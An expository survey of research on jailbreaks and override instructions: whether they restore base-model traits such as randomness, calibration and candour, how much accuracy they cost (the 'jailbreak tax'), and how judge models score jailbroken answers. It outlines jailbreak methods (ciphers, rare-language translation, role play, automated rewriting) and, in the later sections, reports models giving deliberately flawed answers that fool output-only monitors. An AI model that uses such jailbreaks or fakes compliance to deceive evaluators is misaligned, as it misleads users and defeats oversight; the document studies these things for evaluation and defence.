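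Random choices are a cleaner test because the correct distribution is known. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 base models and four assistants made from them for a random whole number from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers from each. The assistants strongly favoured 7, and Meta's assistant chose it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 most often, but their answers were spread much more evenly. In rock paper scissors against an opponent that could see the model's move probabilities, the 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more rounds per hundred than it won, while Meta's assistant lost 50 more than it won. In a small contest, people judged the base models' poems the most original but found the assistants' poems more pleasant.

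When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, some of the larger assistants spread their choices more evenly than the base model did. They did this by avoiding repeats, but a random list of ten such numbers most often contains three repeats. An assistant can therefore look more random than its base model on one measure while behaving less like that model.

None of these studies included an override instruction, but adding one would be easy. A tester could ask for a single number in several hundred new conversations, some with the instruction and others with neutral text of the same length. If the assistant still answered 7 most of the time with the instruction, at least this effect of its training would have survived. If the sevens disappeared, the tester would still have to compare the whole distribution of answers with the base model's before concluding that the earlier model had returned.

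A chat model's answers can vary less because each one covers more. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on open-ended and controversial questions. The chat model's answers were more alike but far longer, and a single one often covered points that the base model made only over several attempts. Anything in the base model's answers that the chat model's lacked tended to be unhelpful. A user who got the base model back might therefore get less information per answer. This doesn't explain why chat models give less varied random numbers, since a random number has no points to combine.

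By adding examples and hints about content to the prompt, Lake and colleagues made base models give answers that were as similar to the chat model's as the chat model's own answers were to each other. By the same standard, an override instruction that restored the base model should make the chat model's answers as similar to the base model's as the base model's own answers are to each other.

### How much variety a prompt recovers

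Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the loss to the people who rate answers, who tend to prefer familiar text. They looked at 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct, and found that text more probable under a base model tended to get higher ratings for helpfulness. They therefore write the reward as the answer's true quality, r_true(x, y), plus α times the log of its probability under the reference model, with some noise. With that reward, the training objective given earlier has the solution

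π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same, so training raises the reference probabilities to the power γ. If γ = 2, a joke that was ten times as likely as another becomes a hundred times as likely. The order of the answers doesn't change, so if the base model is the reference, the assistant's most likely joke was already the base model's most likely joke, much as 7 was already its most likely number. A higher temperature should then undo the effect for one-token answers, but West and Potts found that the bias in random numbers persisted when they allowed for temperature, so the theory is probably incomplete.

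Zhang and colleagues propose prompting a model for several answers with a probability for each, without mentioning its training. They tested this prompt by having Tulu 3 70B continue poems, and scored the variety of the continuations on a scale where 100% is the maximum.

| Version of the model | Ordinary request | Request for several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4 (reference level) | – |
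| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8 | about 30 |
| After DPO as well | 10.8 | about 30 |

After DPO, the model had 23.8% of the base model's variety with an ordinary request and 66.8% with the prompt, so the prompt recovered a little over half of the variety that training had removed.

This is the best evidence that a prompt can bring back a trait of the base model, but the table also shows that the prompt doesn't work by cancelling human feedback. The prompt raised variety to about the same level in the model that had not yet had preference training. An instruction that fully undid only the preference training should return the score just to 20.8, because most of the drop in variety had happened earlier, in supervised fine-tuning.

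Models lose output variety at different stages of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two assistants, one of them a reasoning model, that were trained in the same stages but on different data. Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety in the reasoning model and 38% in the other, which lost more of it during DPO. Even if a prompt could undo the reasoning model's RLHF, most of the base model's variety would still be missing.

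Asking for a list may account for much of the added variety. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers to simple questions within its first 100 answers when plainly asked for all of them, compared with 77.6% when given the original prompt from Zhang and colleagues. The figures for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were 92.4% and 89.3%. A model writing a list can avoid repeating its earlier answers, which isn't the same as drawing repeatedly from the base model's distribution.

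Still, some information about that distribution seems to be available to the assistant. When Zhang and colleagues simply asked for the name of a US state, they kept getting answers like California and Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with probabilities, the average probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text. Their prompt also didn't reduce safety in their tests. Variety can evidently return without a loss of refusals, so neither change is good evidence of the other.

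Users may also be unable to undo part of the narrowing. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers chat software puts around each message make answers more alike, even at high temperatures. The software puts the same markers around an override instruction typed into a chatbot.

### The poem that kept rhyming

The closest thing to a harmless test of an actual jailbreak is an anecdote from an online forum. Early versions of ChatGPT were notoriously bad at writing poems without rhymes, and one commenter reported that no jailbreak they tried on GPT-3 or GPT-4 fixed this. One popular jailbreak worked on GPT-4 through OpenAI's developer interface, but the model still rhymed when asked not to. It admitted the mistake when the commenter pointed out the rhymes, then rhymed again. The jailbroken models also didn't start completing random web text, as base models do. The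 commenter concluded that the jailbreak had reversed the assistant persona rather than erased it.

This is one person's recollection of old models, without counts or a comparison with the base model. But the idea is good, because rhyming when asked not to is a side effect of training that few jailbreak writers would think to mention. A model that was only acting unrestricted would probably keep doing it. A systematic test would request unrhymed poems from the base model, the assistant, and the assistant under several jailbreaks, then count the rhymes with a program. If a current model can already write unrhymed verse, the test would need a different quirk, and the preference for 7 might work.

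A model's internal activations provide some evidence for the idea of a reversed persona. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) examined a model fine-tuned to have an evil character. Jailbreaks that invoked a matching persona strongly activated the direction associated with that character, while direct malicious requests left its activation near normal. However, the study compared jailbreaks that succeeded with direct requests that failed, and it took the activations from the answers. An evil answer might activate the direction regardless of what caused it. The character also came from fine-tuning, so an ordinary assistant may behave differently.

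### Confidence

According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and instruction tuning and human-feedback training make calibration worse even when they improve accuracy. One reason may be that most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

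Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions from each of two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They drew 12 answers per question and used the spread of the answers to predict whether the model was right. Their score is the chance that a wrong answer comes with more spread than a right one, so guessing would give 50%. (Strictly, this measures how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, which is not quite the same as calibration.)

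| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, one wording | 87.5 | 77.8 |
| Chat model, one wording | 79.2 | 68.1 |
| Base model, six wordings | 88.1 | 77.9 |
| Chat model, six wordings | 83.6 | 73.1 |

Spreading the 12 answers over six wordings of the question closed about half of the gap for the chat model and hardly changed the base model's results. As with variety, changing the input recovered part of what was lost in training, without mentioning training. But here the improvement came from combining many answers, and no single answer became more reliable.

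Removing the chat template may make a model's answers more varied, but it doesn't make its stated confidence more accurate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models directly how confident they were, and found that instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated than base models, with or without the template. An override instruction that produced a more candid tone might mislead readers further, because a blunt answer can sound more certain than a hedged one even if it is no more likely to be right.

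Liu found that when all ten of an assistant's answers fell into one group, their agreement contained no information about whether they were correct, even though giving the same answer ten times makes an assistant look dependable. A real return to the base model would make the answers less consistent, but their spread would be more informative to someone who sampled many of them. A chatbot user who asks once would be exposed to the inconsistency without being able to use the spread.

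### Instructions not to flatter

Many people who write override instructions want the model to stop flattering them. Human-feedback training can increase flattery, or sycophancy, including agreement with a user's false beliefs, because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. The direct tests of prompts against sycophancy use ordinary instructions to be frank, not override instructions. For example, one prompt in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tells the model to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and to say clearly when they are wrong.

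*FIGS* (2026) measured sycophancy over several turns, with and without such instructions in the system prompt. The table shows failure rates in percent for a prompt with instructions to hold a position under pressure but remain warm where appropriate.

| Model | No instruction | Frank but warm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 | 24.9 |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1 | 28.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3 | 18.7 |
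| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4 | 8.2 |

A colder prompt that demanded a strictly factual manner lowered these rates by another 5–18 points. But the models then failed to give warranted validation in 8.2–41.8% of cases, compared with at most 2 cases in 110 under the warmer prompt. On Gemini, the colder prompt cut sycophancy by a further 17.5 points but raised the rate of missing validation by 40.9 points. A blanket instruction to drop flattery also removes appropriate responses that resemble it.

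So an instruction can greatly change this product of training, but it relies on another product of training, the tendency to follow instructions.

A prompt can change a model's manner much more than its accuracy. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), telling models that the information they were given might be right or wrong improved accuracy under pressure by only 1.6–3.6 points, while further training improved it by 31.9–46.4. Asking the models to reason step by step sometimes lowered accuracy, by up to 6.4 points. These results come from older models and a different test, so they don't contradict *FIGS*, but they are a reason not to treat a firmer tone as a sign of better answers.

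An instruction to stand firm can even reduce accuracy, because users are sometimes right to object. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability a. After the user objects, it abandons a right answer with probability c and corrects a wrong one with probability s. The objection changes its accuracy by

(1 − a) × s − a × c.

With a = 0.8, c = 0.05 and s = 0.3, the gain is 2 points. An instruction that made the model ignore all objections would bring both c and s to zero, and the gain would disappear. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that such a trade-off depends on the length of the reply. When the model had no room to finish its reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also suppressed self-correction. With enough room, the two were separate effects, and self-correction was the larger. A user who demands a blunt one-line answer may therefore be asking for the conditions in which firmness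 does the most harm.

### Claims of experience

Some users take a chatbot's statements about itself as a sign that its training has weakened, especially if it says it is conscious, which developers often train models to deny. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) tested seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Their prompt told the models to keep their attention on their own focusing and did not mention consciousness. They then asked the models about any present experience and had a judge model classify the answers. They ran each model 50 times per condition.

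Five models claimed an experience in every run, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96% of runs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 66%. The controls were a history-writing task, a request for ideas about consciousness, and no preparation. Six models almost never claimed an experience in these conditions, but Claude 4 Opus did in 82%, 22% and 100% of runs, respectively. The judge counted every Opus run without preparation as a claim of experience. It may have overcounted, because the sample answers that Berg and colleagues print from those runs express uncertainty.

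They also looked in Llama 3.3 70B for features (components of the activations) related to deception and role play. With the same prompt, the model said it was conscious in 96% of runs when they suppressed these features and in 16% when they amplified them. If the claims were just a performance, one might expect the opposite.

Suppressing the features might instead have weakened the effects of feedback training in general. Berg and colleagues tested this by applying the same steering to requests for five kinds of content that such training discourages (violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm), with 20 runs of each. On a scale from 1 to 5, the answers averaged 1.00–1.35 with the features suppressed and 1.00–2.05 with them amplified. Suppression did not lead the model to produce the discouraged content, and the largest difference was for toxic text, which scored higher with the features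 amplified.

This is fairly good evidence that the steering didn't cause a general loosening, at least in this model. But the check didn't test whether the self-focus prompt alone had loosened anything, and it didn't cover the commercial models. It also doesn't rule out that the steering weakened only the trained denial of consciousness. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that partial interference with training remains possible and that base models would be needed to settle the question.

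Even a comparison with base models would be hard to interpret. Berg and colleagues cite earlier work by Perez and others in which 52-billion-parameter models, both base and fine-tuned, agreed with 90–95% consistency that they were conscious, and with 80–85% consistency that they were moral patients (beings whose interests matter morally). Base models learn from text by people, who write about their own experiences in the first person, so they would probably make such claims whether or not the claims were true of them.

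### A hidden belief or a role

An "unfiltered" opinion might be something the model represents as true but has learned not to say. The censored Chinese models described earlier, for example, usually withheld knowledge they had of specific events. Berg and colleagues' steering results also give this reading some support, since suppressing features related to deception and role-play made denials of experience less common. Models gave truthful answers to 44% of TruthfulQA questions when these features were suppressed, compared with 20% when they were amplified. But there is no figure for the unsteered model, so the gap may exist only because amplifying the features made answers less truthful.

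The other reading is that the user asked for a character with suppressed opinions, and the model supplied opinions to fit. Berg and colleagues allow that the model might do this by imitating human self-description without internally marking it as role play, which their steering would not detect. The introspection experiments also give little reason to think that a model can look up what it would have said without its training. The role reading is probably the better default when an override prompt describes the kind of answer the user wants, because that description is enough to explain the answer.

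Researchers could try to tell a belief from a role by changing the wording of the prompt or the character's name. A role should change with the description, whereas a belief should stay roughly the same and affect answers to related questions that the prompt never mentioned. Stable answers would not prove that the model holds a belief, though, since a familiar character can be stable too.

The earlier model may have no single view to uncover on disputed questions. Lake and colleagues collected five answers to each of 434 controversial questions. The Llama 2 chat model mostly presented both sides, and did so consistently. The base model usually took one side, but its answers were much less consistent. A user who got past the training would usually have received a definite yes or no, but might have received the opposite by asking again.

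## Tests with known right answers

A jailbroken model can answer a question instead of refusing and still get it wrong. To measure how often this happens, researchers need to ask questions with known answers, both with and without the jailbreak.

### More willing, less able

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, began with a published result they couldn't reproduce. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time, and printed the opening of a dangerous-looking answer. Souly and colleagues sent the same request three times and read the answers to the end. All three opened much like the published one, but none contained anything useful.

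They then built a benchmark, StrongREJECT, to tell such empty answers from real ones. It consists of 313 forbidden requests and a judge model that gives each answer the score

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1. An empty answer therefore scores as low as a refusal. To check the scoring, five people rated 1,361 answers from four models. On the same 0-to-1 scale, a search for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overrated them by 0.01. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search tended to rank jailbreaks in the opposite order from people (correlation −0.39).

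Under the stricter scoring, the best of 37 jailbreaks averaged 0.74 on GPT-4o, and most stayed below 0.2. Many of the low scores could reflect refusals, but Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks also make models less capable. They tested this in two experiments where refusals should not affect the result. In one, they sent the jailbroken requests to Dolphin, an open model that answers forbidden requests anyway because its developers had trained away its safety training. In the other, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and sent them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were better at ending refusals in ordinary models tended to produce lower scores.

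In an earlier version of the paper, Souly and colleagues tried ten jailbreaks on GPT-4, which answered 78% of the MMLU questions correctly without one. Its accuracy fell to 35% with a simple letter-substitution cipher, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and to below 50% with translation into Hmong or Zulu. These figures exclude answers that didn't pick one of the four options.

Jailbreaks that use ciphers or rare languages predictably cause errors because they make the question itself hard to read. Dolphin's answers also got somewhat worse when a jailbreak only asked for an unusual format that the model was able to write, such as an encyclopedia article.

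However, the link between willingness and lower ability is probably weaker than it looks. Souly and colleagues measured willingness by searching for refusal phrases, so a jailbreak that makes the model write gibberish scores high on willingness and low on ability. The MMLU samples also had only about 170 questions each, which gives an accuracy of 78% a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The test can therefore detect a large drop but not a loss of two or three points.

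StrongREJECT's scores for forbidden requests also depend on which model judges them. When Huang and colleagues ran its scoring method with GPT-5.1 as the judge, it identified none of the real successes in their test set, although weaker judge models did better. Questions with fixed answers mostly avoid this problem, because a program can mark them.

### Measuring the jailbreak tax

It is hard to say how much accuracy a jailbreak costs on genuinely forbidden requests. Marking the answers takes expertise, and nobody knows how well the model would have answered if it had been willing all along. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, solved both problems by making models refuse harmless questions. Their method had four steps:

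1. They measured how often the ordinary model was right on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biology and 1,000 school maths problems. For some tests they added competition maths.
2. They made the model refuse these questions.
3. They used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway.
4. They set the refusals aside and counted how many of the remaining answers were right.

For the second step, they either told the model in its system prompt not to answer questions on the topic, or fine-tuned it on examples of refusals. Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the maths problems with the system prompt and 95.5% after fine-tuning. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training. They used GPT-4o to reword maths problems to seem to be about bombs or drug smuggling, and Claude refused 92.8% of these. For comparison, they gave Claude versions about unicorns and magic potions, which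 are just as odd but harmless.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is missing from the answers it gives under a jailbreak:

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil.

BaseUtil is the ordinary model's accuracy on all the questions, and JailUtil is the jailbroken model's accuracy on those it didn't refuse.

Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, and 60% of the answers it gives under a jailbreak are correct. The tax is (80 − 60) / 80, or 25%. If only half of the attempts get an answer, just 30% of all questions are answered correctly. The tax excludes unanswered questions, so a user also needs to know the success rate.

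A low success rate can also distort the measured tax, because the questions on which a jailbreak works may be easier or harder than the rest. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model normally gets all the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right, so its overall accuracy is again 80%. If a jailbreak works only on the easy questions and lowers accuracy on them to 75%, the measured tax is about 6%, although the real loss on those questions is 25%. This could matter in practice, since some of the jailbreaks rarely worked. One succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biology questions.

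### From no loss to 92%

Jailbreaks that got answers about equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts. In the tests on Llama 3.1 70B with the system prompt, the most damaging method used a second language model to keep rewriting the prompt until Llama answered. It removed 91% of the model's accuracy on school maths, which would lower the normal 93.9% to about 8%. The largest loss that Nikolić and colleagues report in any test is 92%. Fine-tuning the refusals away and filling the prompt with many example answers both reduced accuracy only slightly.

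The worst losses may have come in maths partly because of the format of the questions. The same Llama model normally got 79.2% of the biology questions right, and guessing blindly among four options would still get 25%, a tax of 68%. Maths problems without options have no such minimum score from guessing, so the tax can be higher.

The rewriting model may also have damaged the questions themselves, although the researchers told it to change only the context around them. If it dropped a needed detail or made it vague, even a model with its abilities intact would have got the answer wrong.

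Some errors clearly came from the answering model. In one case, the model received a reworded problem after 100 example questions and answers. It complied instead of refusing and gave a detailed explanation, but it made a mistake at an intermediate step and answered 7 when the correct answer was 20 kilograms. A reader who didn't check the arithmetic would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

Two rewriting methods got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%, depending on the jailbreak. This test is the most realistic one because the refusals came from the developer's own safety training.

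Nikolić and colleagues found that the taxes were about as high for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as for the 8-billion-parameter one. Harder problems did not consistently lead to higher taxes. The most damaging method reduced accuracy by more than 80% on the hardest competition problems, but by even more on school maths.

Teaching a model to refuse one subject left its other abilities intact. A small Llama model scored 83.6% on questions about the humanities and social sciences before the researchers trained it to refuse maths, and 84.1% or 84.6% afterwards, depending on the method. So the drop in accuracy under jailbreaks comes from the jailbreaks rather than the added refusals.

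The baseline in these experiments, which the paper calls unaligned, is an ordinary finished assistant. A tax of zero therefore means that the jailbroken model did as well as that assistant, and is not evidence that the jailbreak restored the base model.

The tax may also be small for some jailbreaks on longer tasks. Nikolić and colleagues cite AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark in which models use tools to carry out harmful tasks. AgentHarm found little loss of ability, but it tested only one jailbreak and used a judge model for part of the scoring.

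### Stronger models lose less

All the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement on newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. (They are not the group that studied changes to model weights.) The four researchers, all at Anthropic, tested five of the company's models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They ran Opus 4.6 both normally and with maximum step-by-step thinking.

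Most of their 28 jailbreaks came from people Anthropic had invited to attack its safeguards, through a public bounty programme or as professional testers. Nineteen were ciphers that disguised the request, and often the answer too. The other nine used techniques such as role play, fake context and optimised strings of characters. The researchers applied each jailbreak to harmless questions from five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. The table gives the percentage of right answers without a jailbreak and the average with one.

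| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6 → 39.1 | 85.9 → 70.9 | 92.4 → 87.3 |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2 → 55.1 | 88.7 → 83.5 | 89.9 → 87.8 |
| Virology | 47.9 → 32.7 | 70.8 → 62.4 | 71.9 → 67.4 |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 → 37.5 | 67.6 → 64.6 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
| DNA cloning | 57.6 → 39.7 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 97.0 → 73.2 |

Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points), and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7% (7.1 points). The strongest configuration lost only about 2% under an automated attack that can get past Anthropic's external filters.

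Nearly two-thirds of the 7.7% average loss comes from the DNA cloning test. Without that test, the average would be about 3.5%. The cloning scores are multiples of one thirty-third, which suggests that the test has only 33 questions, so each question is worth about 3 points and the result is rather uncertain. The result still matters because the questions require long chains of reasoning and are closer to real work than a quiz is.

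A jailbreak often reduced a model to roughly the level of an unjailbroken model one or two steps below it in the range. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking still beat unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. Because a jailbroken frontier model can be more capable than a slightly older model working normally, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less dangerous.

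### Where the losses come from

Much of the improvement in stronger models came from being better at decoding the ciphered questions. In transcripts from three of the models, Zhu and colleagues found that decoding a question successfully correlated strongly (0.79) with answering it correctly. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

Ciphers can also impair a model's reasoning after it has read the question. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo and others, which found that models reason badly when they have to write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately.

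Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that need more reasoning. To estimate how much reasoning a benchmark needs, the researchers compared the model's accuracy when it had to answer at once with its accuracy when it could reason first. The difference was about 1 point for biosecurity knowledge and 25 points for graduate-level science. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on the knowledge test and 21.8% on the science test. But there are only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length, and Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive.

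This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that the tax was no higher on harder maths problems. Even the easy maths problems require some reasoning, whereas many biosecurity questions require only recall.

Jailbreaks that added more tokens reduced accuracy more, with a correlation of 0.69 across the 28 prompts. The correlation held among the ciphers (0.59) and among the nine other prompts (0.72), so it wasn't just due to a difference between the two kinds. How unusual the text was, measured by how poorly a model predicted it, made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for length.

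The largest losses for a strong model came in a preliminary test on research tasks, in which the model used tools and delegated work to copies of itself. Zhu and colleagues tried nine jailbreaks on 30 tasks, using a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. The average loss was 40%, which would lower the model's normal score of 58.6% to about 35%. Losses ranged from 1.7% with one cipher to 75.6% with a prompt that used no cipher. On the question-and-answer tests, the same model's average loss was 8–15%.

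The 40% is hard to interpret. Without pressure to keep using the cipher, an agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain language, which a monitor could easily have read. The researchers therefore pushed it to stay in cipher throughout, but it did so in only 28–76% of its turns, depending on the cipher. A skilled attacker might find a method that reduces performance less. For an ordinary user, it may matter more that small errors can accumulate over a long task, so a jailbreak that hardly affects single answers may still do harm there.

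### Why the studies disagree

Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from larger models, while Zhu and colleagues found a large one. One likely reason is that the studies tested models in different ranges of ability. On biosecurity questions, the three Llama models normally scored 69.5%, 79.2% and 82.8%, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Claude models, scored 82.2%. The questions and instructions were not identical, but the strongest Llama model seems about as capable as the weakest Claude model. A model may need a certain level of ability to handle a jailbreak and a question at the same time.

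The two studies also used different kinds of prompt. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates that kept the whole question, and left out attacks that need another language model to compose them. Those attacks had the highest taxes in the earlier study. Although a better model can learn to read a cipher, it can't recover a detail that a rewriting program has removed from the question, so a rewritten prompt might still reduce Opus 4.6's accuracy.

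The scoring method also affects the results. Zhu and colleagues asked every question in ten ways, for instance by telling the model to explain its reasoning first or to criticise its own answer. For each jailbreak and benchmark, they kept the version with the highest accuracy. They did the same for the baseline, so the comparison is fair in that respect, and the method is a sensible way to model a determined attacker. But no single version was best in more than about 20% of cases, and using the same one throughout would have lowered accuracy under most jailbreaks by several points. Somebody who pastes in a prompt and asks a question once may lose more accuracy than the published average loss.

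Zhu and colleagues counted every question a model didn't answer correctly as an error. If a model refused a harmless question because it recognised the jailbreak around it, as Claude v1.3 had done, the refusal added to the measured loss, whereas Nikolić and colleagues would have left it out. The two sets of percentages therefore aren't strictly comparable, though the effect is probably small here, since most of the losses are small.

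How a person asks a question can affect accuracy far more than a jailbreak does. Without any jailbreak, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking got 92.4% of the graduate-level science questions right under the best way of asking, but only 59.1% when it had to answer immediately. That is a drop of 33 points, compared with 5 for the average jailbreak. On biosecurity knowledge, the same restriction lowered accuracy by only 3 points. A prompt that demands a short, blunt answer with no explanation could therefore make a model much less accurate on difficult questions, even if the instruction to ignore safety training had no effect.

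### Plain override instructions

None of these studies tested a message in which a user simply tells a model to ignore its human-feedback training. The closest case is the simplest jailbreak in the study by Nikolić and colleagues, which told the model to answer questions on the forbidden topic. On Llama 3.1 70B, it ended the refusals without reducing accuracy on biology or maths. But the test was easy because the refusals came from a system prompt, so the jailbreak only had to override another instruction, not the effects of training. The jailbreak was also placed in the system prompt, where a chatbot user normally can't write.

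The nine jailbreaks without ciphers in Zhu and colleagues' study also resemble override instructions more than the other nineteen do. In every model above Haiku 4.5, they generally reduced accuracy by less than 10% of its normal level. The correlation with length also suggests a small loss, since a bare override instruction adds perhaps a hundred tokens, while the typical jailbreak in that study added thousands. The loss from a short override instruction on a strong model is therefore probably small, and possibly zero. A substantial loss is more likely on a small model, or with a long prompt that adds a character and rules about format.

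There is no sign that jailbreaks improve accuracy. If safety training made models less accurate and jailbreaks undid that effect, accuracy should rise under at least some of them. The average score over the 28 jailbreaks never exceeded the normal score for any Claude model on any benchmark, and equalled it only once. However, the models normally answer these questions willingly, so the tests can't show what would happen with facts that a developer has trained a model to hide.

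The evidence on current models also comes from one company's products, and no replication on another model family seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The questions are harmless stand-ins, chosen because a program can mark them. Zhu and colleagues assume the losses would be similar for the forbidden requests the jailbreaks were meant for. Multiple-choice tests also can't detect an invented detail in an otherwise sound explanation, a common problem in open-ended answers.

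The earlier comparison between an override instruction and neutral text would also work with questions from a standard benchmark. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77% between two separate sets of questions, each set would need about 2,900 questions, roughly 17 times as many as the MMLU test on GPT-4o used.

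## Audits of what the answers contain

People usually ask a chatbot for explanations, instructions or opinions, which are harder to mark than multiple-choice answers. Jailbreak researchers mostly use a judge model to mark them, so its mistakes affect the success rates they publish.

### How a judge model scores an answer

In the simplest arrangement, the judge model receives the forbidden request and the answer, and labels the jailbreak a success or a failure. It usually has no correct answer for comparison and no access to outside sources, so its verdict depends on its training and on how the text reads. A list of numbered steps with exact quantities looks like compliance whether or not the quantities are right. Under StrongREJECT's formula, an invented answer rated 0.8 for being specific and 0.9 for being convincing scores 0.85, the same as a true answer with those ratings.

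Other methods give the judge more structure. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, while JailMeter extracts the relevant passages and judges only those. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six methods with human labels, using the same underlying judge for the five that need one. One test set had 330 non-refusal answers from GPT-4o mini, and people counted only 73 as successes. JADES matched the human labels on 95.2% of the answers and StrongREJECT on 93.0%. A method that gives one overall verdict matched them on 85.5%, but more than a third of the answers it marked as successes were failures according to the human labels.

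The choice of judge can matter as much as the method. Huang and colleagues, who compiled the 330 answers, ran StrongREJECT on them with GPT-4o mini as the judge. It agreed with people on 81% of the answers but found only about a quarter of the real successes. Agreement is a misleading measure here, because a judge that rejected everything would agree with people on 78% of the answers. One of the eight existing methods that Huang and colleagues tested scored exactly that and found no successes. Another accepted nearly everything and agreed with people on only 29%.

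### Deliberately false answers

Some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but contain deliberate errors. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found that these answers fooled every output-only monitor they tested, though probes on the model's activations could detect them. The tendency to give such answers varied unpredictably even within a model family, and more capable models were better at producing them. So a user who gets an answer after an override instruction may have received a deliberately wrong one.

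Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, used these answers to test the judges. They took responses from models that had chosen fake compliance over refusal in a multiple-choice experiment, removed requests that a moderation filter classified as harmless, and kept one response per request, for a total of 154. Each evaluation method in the table used Gemini 3 Flash as its judge.

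| Evaluation method | Fake answers labelled successful (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge model | 57.8 |
| Judge model with web search | 57.1 |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5 |
| JADES | 79.2 |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8 |
| SEAV | 42.2 |

SEAV, the researchers' own method, splits an answer into steps, checks each step against web search results, and checks whether the steps could work in that order. A judge model then scores how well somebody could follow the whole procedure. SEAV still accepted 42.2% of the fakes, though only 18.2% with a different judge model. It agreed with human labels on 91.6% of 262 ordinary answers, about as often as StrongREJECT did, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything.

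Wu and colleagues did not separately check that each of the 154 answers was false. Some of the "successes" may be real, because a model may have tried to include an error and failed, or put it somewhere harmless. The figures are therefore better evidence of the differences between methods than of any one method's exact error rate.

The fake answers were unusually detailed. In a follow-up check, a judge model found specifics such as quantities or named materials in 85.7% of them, compared with 44.6% of the relevant answers in an ordinary benchmark. Some of the gap is because the benchmark included failed jailbreaks. Still, a judge that treats detail as a sign of success will tend to rate fakes like these highly.

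Most methods were also not very sensitive to the order of the steps. Wu and colleagues took 137 sets of how-to instructions and rearranged each so that at least one step came before something it depended on. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on 1.5% of the instructions it had originally accepted, and SEAV on 61.0%. The plain judge model changed 71.9% of its verdicts, but it also changed 26.6% when the new order was still workable, so part of its apparent sensitivity was inconsistency.

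SEAV rejected 51.0%, 34.7% and 22.1% of the multi-step answers that three existing datasets had counted as successes, and none of the 77 in a fourth. Nobody has independently established whether SEAV or the earlier labels are right where the two disagree.

### Answers that drift from the request

An answer can also be accurate but answer a different question from the one the user asked. Many jailbreaks disguise the request, and the disguise can change its meaning. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewriting method that could turn a request about stealing sensitive information into one about ordinary theft. A judge looking for harmful content may count the answer as a success even though the user didn't get what they asked for.

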